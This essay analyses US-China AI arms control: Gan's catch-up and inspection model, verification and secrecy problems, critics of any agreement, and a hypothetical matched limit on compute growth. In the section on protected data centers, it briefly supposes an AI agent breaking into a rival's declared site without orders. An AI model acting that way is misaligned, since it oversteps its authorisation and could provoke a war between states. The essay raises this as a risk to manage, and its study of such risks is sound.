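A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. It relies on its own research instead of copying, so it doesn't slow down as it gets closer. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection, and at Gan's standard cost the agreement never begins. The agreement becomes possible if inspections cost half as much, because the countries then need a window of 3.45 months.

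If the two countries are also equally capable, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a cheating country needs what would normally be a year of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but never begins if six months' progress is enough.

Rivals usually find equal limits easier to accept, as the Soviets did in 1972, because equal limits make an agreement look fair. With AI, equal limits also make the agreement harder to police, which is awkward for arms control.

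The result seems to favor keeping China behind, but doing so has a modest effect. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, roughly as chip controls might, increases the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader increases it to 14.9 months. Better security at American laboratories might therefore gain the United States more time than tighter chip controls.

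Only Washington gets those extra months of warning, too. Beijing would need time to respond to an American breach, and Gan simply assumes that it has 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. A large American lead could also weaken China's motive to comply. When Gan assumes that the leader would win 55 percent of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement fails after month 10.8.

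### Secrets that inspectors might learn

According to Gan's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance can itself threaten a country's security. A government needs to see enough to catch its rival cheating, but the rival can safely show only what would not help an attacker. If catching cheating requires seeing more than the rival can safely show, no inspection satisfies both, even when both would prefer the agreement to a race.

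AI data centers contain much that a government would want to hide, including model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work. The draft treaty would give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Although inspectors could not take data away, they could remember what they saw.

Gan counts only the money and staff that inspections require. If each government worried as much about exposing its secrets as about those expenses, the total burden of inspection would double, and in the model the agreement would never begin.

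Limiting how fast data can leave a computer protects an AI model much better than it protects the ideas behind it. Suppose inspectors repeat a data center's work on a sealed computer that can send out only 1,000 bits per second. Stealing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters through that connection would take about 250 years, but sending out a ten-page description of a new training method, at about 30 kilobytes, would take four minutes.

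Zero-knowledge proofs could help more. They show mathematically that a computer followed certain rules without revealing the data it used. Producing one can take a million times as much computing as the original work, so inspectors could demand proofs only for tiny samples. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects that research in the next few years could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns. IFP, a Washington research institute, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would be worthwhile even if the two governments never agreed to a pause, because they would learn which inspections each could tolerate.

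Plan A avoids part of the problem by making research public, since inspectors can't reveal what has already been published. But publication would also help the follower copy the leader, which shortens the leader's response window in Gan's model.

Coe and Vaynman's objection is therefore weakest for commercial data centers and still strong for military and intelligence sites. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspection at those sites, which makes the treaty more acceptable but leaves a gap where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

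### Cheating and the case for denial

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any such agreement. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. They add that because China is behind, it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

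They also think AI can't be inspected, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that meaningful arms control between adversaries with different strategic cultures is politically impossible. They believe AI is an even harder case than the weapons Gray wrote about, because its military and commercial forms look the same. They propose instead to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud services and expertise as completely as possible.

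The risk of cheating is a reason to demand inspections, and the agreements that MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose would not rely on Chinese courts. The Soviet Union cheated on the ABM Treaty, but the United States caught the violation and the Soviets eventually agreed to correct it. The Treaty of Versailles is a more troubling precedent because other governments knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing, so better inspections would not have helped. In Gan's model, too, inspections deter cheating only if the other country is willing to restart its own program.

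Dodge and Hochberg are right that an agreement would be easier to enforce in the United States. An American company that hid a large project would have to fear journalists, lawsuits and its own employees, while a Chinese state project would face much less scrutiny. The draft treaty does not resolve this part of their objection. It offers asylum to whistleblowers but could not protect them inside China, and China could veto short-notice inspections.

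Dodge and Hochberg's claim that AI can't be inspected is partly right, since counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. But the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power, on which advanced AI depends, one of the most promising things to verify. Dodge and Hochberg also call hardware the most visible of the inputs they want to deny to China. If Washington can track smuggled chips without Beijing's help, it should be able to count declared chips if Beijing cooperates. Small clusters, finished models and research done by AI are much harder to check.

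Gray's argument, as Dodge and Hochberg present it, goes too far. The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries with very different political systems, and the ABM Treaty limited both for thirty years. But each side still had its nuclear missiles. A pause on AI would require each government to give up what may be the most powerful technology available to it and to trust inspectors to find any breach in time. Gray's thesis is more convincing as a warning about agreements that require this much than as a rule about adversaries.

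Denial also has the weakness that Dodge and Hochberg see in treaties. They describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organizations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, and conclude that nobody polices these routes rigorously enough. They expect American control of key technologies to last five to ten years at best. After that, China would have more chips of its own, and Gan's results suggest that an agreement would be harder to police. Denial might therefore give the United States more time, but Washington would waste that time if it ruled out an agreement altogether.

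They also warn that sharing dangerous technology for peaceful purposes can help countries build weapons, as some did with nuclear technology after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in 1953. To address this danger, the draft treaty presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, use the equipment to build up a chip industry and then leave.

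### The two proposals under the test questions

Both proposals are clearly reciprocal between the United States and China, but less so for other countries. The draft treaty would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, and those that joined would initially have no seat on the council.

On the strict reading, a working pause could do more than any current American policy to reduce the motive for preventive war. A Chinese government that knew the American lead was not growing would have less reason to fight before it fell further behind. A response window of several months would also give both governments time to investigate a suspicious data center, whereas a missile warning might leave them only minutes.

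The dangers come mostly from enforcement. The draft treaty permits military strikes on secret projects, which gives a frightened government a legal excuse to attack, and the country attacked is unlikely to honor a promise not to retaliate. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but a faulty sensor or a misread power bill could look like a breach, and governments would be less patient as the response window shortened. Moving chips into declared facilities also gives an attacker a list of targets. The draft treaty would be safer if it let a country restart its own program after a breach but did not authorize attacks.

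As Plan A neared its end in 2040, the weaker country would know that the race, or at least rapid development, was about to resume. If both countries had kept adding chips in the meantime, the old fear of domination could return in a more dangerous form. Matched limits on compute and an agreed pace for the restart would reduce that fear.

Neither proposal would do much to limit the damage if war came anyway. A pause might keep some future AI weapons out of a war, but armed forces could keep using existing models. Harack expects severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI inside weapons.

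An agreement could save a lot of money, especially if it capped chip production, because neither country would have to pay extra to get its chips sooner than the other. The savings would be smaller under Plan A, because data centers would keep growing. But companies would lose business, governments would have to pay for inspections, and researchers would have to accept restrictions that many would consider an attack on scientific freedom.

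On the extended reading, both proposals do much better, because their main purpose is to prevent loss of control over AI. In Gan's scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 24-month pause with safety research reduces that to 7 percent. That result assumes that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe. If each country must finish safely by itself, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is still 79 percent, mainly because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast. A pause would therefore protect both countries much better if they shared their safety research.

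## A US compute policy designed around the three purposes

The draft treaty and Plan A start from the danger of superintelligence. A compute policy based on the three purposes of 1961 would be less ambitious, because it would let both countries keep developing AI.

This design is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it. Any part taken from another writer has that writer's name beside it. Everything else, including the growth limit and its numbers, is invented for illustration.

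### Likelihood: advance notice and protected sites

Each government would give the other 30 days' notice before a company on its side switched on a very large cluster of chips or began a very large training run. The threshold might be 100,000 NVIDIA H100s or the equivalent. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites of that size, so each government would probably notice if the other failed to report one.

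Both governments would also promise not to attack a declared site, break into its computers or cut off its power. Undeclared sites would not have this protection, which gives each side a reason to declare its sites. Computers that run weapons or military communications would not be declared, because no government would promise to spare them in a war. Each country would have to keep them in separate buildings from commercial computers. That would make a first strike on a commercial data center less useful, since the attacked country's forces could still operate.

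The pledge would help mainly in peacetime, when a failed training run might otherwise look like sabotage, but it wouldn't stop a government that had decided to fight.

It would also have to survive accidents. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI agent that broke into a declared site without orders could cause a similar collapse. The two governments could agree in advance to treat an intrusion as an accident if the responsible side promptly reported it through the incident channel and helped stop it.

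The list might include TSMC's factories. This would be the most valuable entry for Washington and probably the hardest to get. Ferguson thinks China's most obvious way to preempt an American advantage in AI would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC. China might not need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Beijing considers Taiwan its own territory and would reject any wording that suggested otherwise, but a list could name factories and shipments without mentioning sovereignty.

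### Damage: halting systems and guarding models

Each government would name the officials who can order a large data center or an automated military operation to stop, and would test those orders every year. Only the owner could use the shutdown switch, because a switch that a rival could reach would be a tempting target in a crisis.

The rival would still need evidence of a halt. Schelling suggested keeping some Russians at strategic points around the United States, where they could observe events and report home at once. Once a crisis began, there might not be time to choose inspectors, brief them and fly them in. A few Chinese engineers could similarly live near the largest American data centers, and American engineers near China's. To confirm that a cluster had stopped, they would need to see its power meters and cooling equipment but not its code. They couldn't confirm that drones or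 hacking agents had stopped, so a truce involving those would depend on how each side saw the other behave.

Both countries would also protect model weights from criminals, terrorists and other governments, since anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without training it. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) describes a precedent. Rogue actors who got hold of one superpower's nuclear weapons could have threatened the other, so the two told each other how they guarded their arsenals. American and Chinese officials could do the same for weights. They would probably not agree to stop spying on each other, so the agreement would cover only theft by third parties.

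Ferguson would go further and have the two countries create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that found serious flaws in widely used software. Such a regime would have to stop companies from publishing the weights of these models. That would be a real concession by China, where companies such as DeepSeek have built their reputations on publishing model weights.

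### Cost: a matched limit on growth

Suppose one country has 10 units of computing capacity and its rival has 3. Without a limit, each country's capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, about as fast as Epoch AI estimates worldwide chip sales have been growing. Under the agreement, neither country's capacity may grow more than 1.5-fold in a year.

| | Stronger side | Weaker side | Weaker side's share of the stronger side's total |
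|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| After a year without a limit | 25 | 7.5 | 30% |
| After a year with the limit | 15 | 4.5 | 30% |

The stronger side buys 5 new units instead of 15, and the weaker side buys 1.5 instead of 4.5. Each buys two-thirds less new capacity, and the ratio between them stays the same.

Together they buy 13 fewer units, but most of those would have served ordinary customers. If the rivalry accounts for a tenth of the buildup, the limit prevents 1.3 units of preparation for war, and the other 11.7 units are lost or delayed business. This is a reason to keep the limit loose. A twofold limit would reduce new purchases by only a third, but companies and voters would find it easier to accept.

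Both governments would count the total processing performance of AI chips and assign it to the country where the user has its headquarters, much as the American remote access rule does. Chips that an American company ran in Qatar would count toward the American total. Washington would have to divide its allowance among companies, perhaps by auctioning permits. The limit would do less to restrain what AI can do, because developers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. Chatham House points to DeepSeek, which competed with better-equipped American companies partly through better memory management and synthetic training data.

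Deep cuts would save more money than a growth limit but would make cheating more dangerous. Schelling warned that when both sides have few weapons, a small number of hidden ones can give a large advantage. If the two countries cut their capacity to 2 and 0.6 units and the weaker one hides 1 more, it has 80 percent as much as its rival. If it hides 1 unit when the declared totals are 15 and 4.5, it has only 37 percent as much.

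Lamberth and Scharre find that simple bans last better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. However, Washington and Moscow managed complicated numerical limits, partly because only two countries had to agree and the limits covered building weapons in peacetime rather than using them in war. A growth limit also needs only two countries to agree and covers peacetime building rather than wartime use.

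### Why the weaker side may refuse

An equal limit would keep China in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it there permanently.

China's answer would probably depend on what it expected to happen without a deal. If Chinese leaders thought better factories would let them grow their compute 3.5-fold a year while the United States grew 2.5-fold, they could expect to catch up in about three and a half years, and the limit would prevent that. If they thought chip controls would hold them to twofold growth, the limit would help them, because without it their compute would fall from 30 percent of the American total to 24 percent after one year and 19 percent after two. American officials would make the same calculation for their own country, so an agreement is most likely when each government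 fears that the race will go badly for it.

Ferguson makes a related argument for starting now. The Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic weapons, but he thinks China needs to talk because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. That gives China a good reason to talk but a weaker one to accept a fixed ratio, since catching up would also make it less vulnerable.

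Washington could offer to let China catch up partway. For example, suppose the weaker side starts with 3 units of compute and may grow 1.8-fold a year, while the stronger side starts with 10 and may grow 1.5-fold. After one year they would have 5.4 and 15 units. The weaker side would have risen from 30 to 36 percent of the stronger side's compute, although the stronger side's lead would also have grown, from 7 units to 9.6. The weaker side would reach 60 percent in just under four years, and both sides would then have the same growth limit. The stronger side would have less than twice as much compute as the weaker, a gap at which both countries in Schelling's missile example could stop. A smaller gap would also leave less time to respond to cheating, which is a reason to narrow it slowly.

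In the first year, the faster limit would give the weaker side an extra 0.9 units. These could be licensed American chips, delivered only to declared sites and after inspectors had confirmed China's count. China would then gain from inspections, and the United States could stop deliveries if China refused inspections.

### A package instead of separate deals

Almost every measure in the design favors one side:

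| Measure | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large clusters and training runs | China | The United States has more to reveal |
| Equal growth limit | United States | It preserves the American lead |
| Faster growth and licensed chips for China | China | They narrow the gap |
| No publishing of dangerous models' weights | United States | Chinese companies rely more on publishing |
| Protection for TSMC | United States | American AI depends more on Taiwan |

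Schelling thought it was probably a sound mathematical principle that the more measures a package contains, the more their biases cancel out. Suppose Washington gains 3 points from the equal limit and Beijing loses 1, while Beijing gains 3 from licensed chips and Washington loses 1. Beijing would refuse the limit alone and Washington would refuse the chips alone, but each gains 2 points if they accept both.

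He also saw the opposite danger, that when experts take a proposal apart to judge its effects, as they must, the separate pieces may be too one-sided to negotiate. But in a large package, a dispute over one part, most likely Taiwan, could hold up the rest.

The existing AI dialogue may be the wrong place to negotiate the growth limit. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The objection is sensible for the incident channel, since neither government should have to agree on a chip ratio before it can report an accident. Separate negotiators could handle the growth limit.

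### What Washington could do alone

The United States could carry out parts of this policy without an international agreement. It could require American companies to report their large clusters and training runs, and it could publish an annual national total. It could also improve security for model weights, move military systems out of commercial data centers, and train inspectors.

Washington could then send Beijing notices for, say, six months and continue only if Beijing began sending its own. This is the kind of informal restraint Schelling had in mind. Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that reciprocity matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Washington should therefore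 begin with steps it can easily reverse.

Informal restraint also requires a clear explanation, because the rival has no agreed text to rely on. American officials would have to say how large a lead is enough.

A growth limit can't remain one-sided for long. If the stronger country in the example limited its growth to 1.5-fold a year while the weaker one grew 2.5-fold, the weaker one would overtake it in about two years and four months. With a lead of seven to one, which is closer to Epoch's estimate of the real lead, it would take almost four years. The newsletter article *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, since no other country can produce a model as advanced. Based on these figures, it could probably slow down for a short time without being overtaken. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect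 China to win the race if American development slows misjudge what Beijing can do. If he is right, China could not keep up 2.5-fold growth, and the United States would have more time.

Beijing's agreement is essential for the pledge on declared sites, the resident engineers, the growth limit and any rule on publishing weights. Most current American measures would stay in some form:

| Present measure | Place in the design |
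|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Stay, because they would be hard to restore if the agreement failed |
| Incident channel | Stays, and also carries notices |
| H200 licensing rule | Changes to a cap on China's total capacity, with sales only to inspected sites |
| Remote access rule | Changes to allow rentals at declared sites, which count toward China's limit |
| Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it | Changes to cover chips in the United States and share national totals |
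| Federal help for data centers | Changes to require registration and separation from military systems |
| A lead with no upper limit | Goes |

According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Washington must choose between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of its controls, though a middle path is more likely. The design combines the two by having Washington enforce the controls strictly but publish the terms on which it would relax them.

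Published terms would at least give Beijing a way out of the controls, which might ease a problem described in The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023). The article distinguishes containing a rival, by denying it technology, from containing the dangers of AI, which requires the rival's help. According to the article, Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help build one non-proliferation system while enforcing another against China.

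### Détente, arms control and pacing

Ferguson's proposal for détente is the closest in spirit to this design. He wants the United States to restrain itself, partly because it can't afford an arms race. The country has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024 and may spend twice as much by 2036. He also wants American companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. But he doesn't propose limiting computing capacity, so the two powers would keep building while his non-proliferation regime kept dangerous models from other countries. The regime would do more to limit damage than to lower costs.

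In 2023 Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison proposed that Biden and Xi discuss AI privately and appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow. Kissinger and Allison dismissed a pause because, in their view, no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. A growth limit avoids this objection because neither side would give up AI.

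The article also considers AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons because it is conceptual and its most important advances happen in people's minds. This is true of algorithms, but the article also says that only the United States and China have the computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and that capacity can be counted. The article's history also supports the design. The superpowers found shared interests even while each was doing all it could to achieve superiority, so the United States and China may not need to be equal before they begin.

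Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that developers slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), suggests legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, but rejects a pause.

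Amodei's main concern is safety, so his plan does best on the extended reading. Its first two steps involve no cooperation with China, but the evaluators could still help with arms control by confirming what American companies reported about their training runs.

The plan in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) is weakest on what China would get. Bauschard wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and he would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead. That protects the United States from being overtaken but gives Beijing little reason to slow down too. Bauschard adds that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. A policy designed around the three purposes would accept a smaller lead in return for a limit that binds both sides.

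### Where the purposes conflict

Licensed chips could make war less likely, but they might also improve China's military AI and so make any war more damaging. Inspecting declared sites would reduce that risk without removing it.

Verification could cost more than the limit saves. In the example, the limit saved 1.3 units on preparation for war, so the agreement would raise total costs if inspections cost more than that. It might still be worth having if it made war less likely. Remote data centers with their own power supplies would also add expense, but they would limit damage.

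A government could also use protected data centers to pursue dominance, which is why Hendrycks and his coauthors would leave them open to attack. This policy would still protect declared sites, because a mistaken attack could start the war it was meant to prevent. If one government misused a protected site, the other would respond by building faster. That is a weaker deterrent than the threat of attack, and it might come too late if a small lead proved decisive.

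Tighter security for model weights creates a similar problem, since the measures that keep thieves out also make it harder for a rival to see what a laboratory is doing.

When the purposes conflict, preventing war should usually come first, because a war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than any data center is worth. But an inspection system that barely reduced the chance of war could waste a great deal of money and political goodwill.

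### How advocates of advantage would change the design

People who think the purpose of arms control is advantage would object to any limit on compute. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that energy, talent and compute decide who leads in AI, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". A growth limit would therefore restrain the United States where it is strongest and leave China free to compete on energy and talent. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Ferguson quotes the company as wanting to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

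Advocates of advantage might accept a limit that favored the United States. If the limit let the United States double its capacity each year while China's grew 1.5-fold, the totals after a year would be 20 and 4.5, and China's capacity would fall to 22.5 percent of the US total. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 only because it got something in return. China would want compensation too, and advocates of advantage would be reluctant to offer licensed chips.

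Goldstein and Salib suggest that Washington instead be ready to pressure China into a mutual deal by threatening "throttling," which in this design would mean tighter chip controls. The threat is compatible with arms control only if Washington would lift the controls once China accepted the limit.

Limiting the agreement's length would be an easier amendment to accept. The agreement could last two years and allow withdrawal on six months' notice, so that Washington could leave if China caught up too fast or American technology improved. Some supporters of superiority accepted the ABM Treaty because it had a similar withdrawal clause. But each renewal would revive Beijing's fear of an American sprint, so the two governments should begin talks on the next term well before the current one ends.

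No amendment would satisfy Dodge and Hochberg, who believe that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Cheating is a serious danger in secret research and small clusters, but a growth limit depends on much larger quantities of compute. If the United States declared 15 units and China declared 4.5, China would have to hide another 3 units, equal to two-thirds of its declared total, to reach even half of American capacity.
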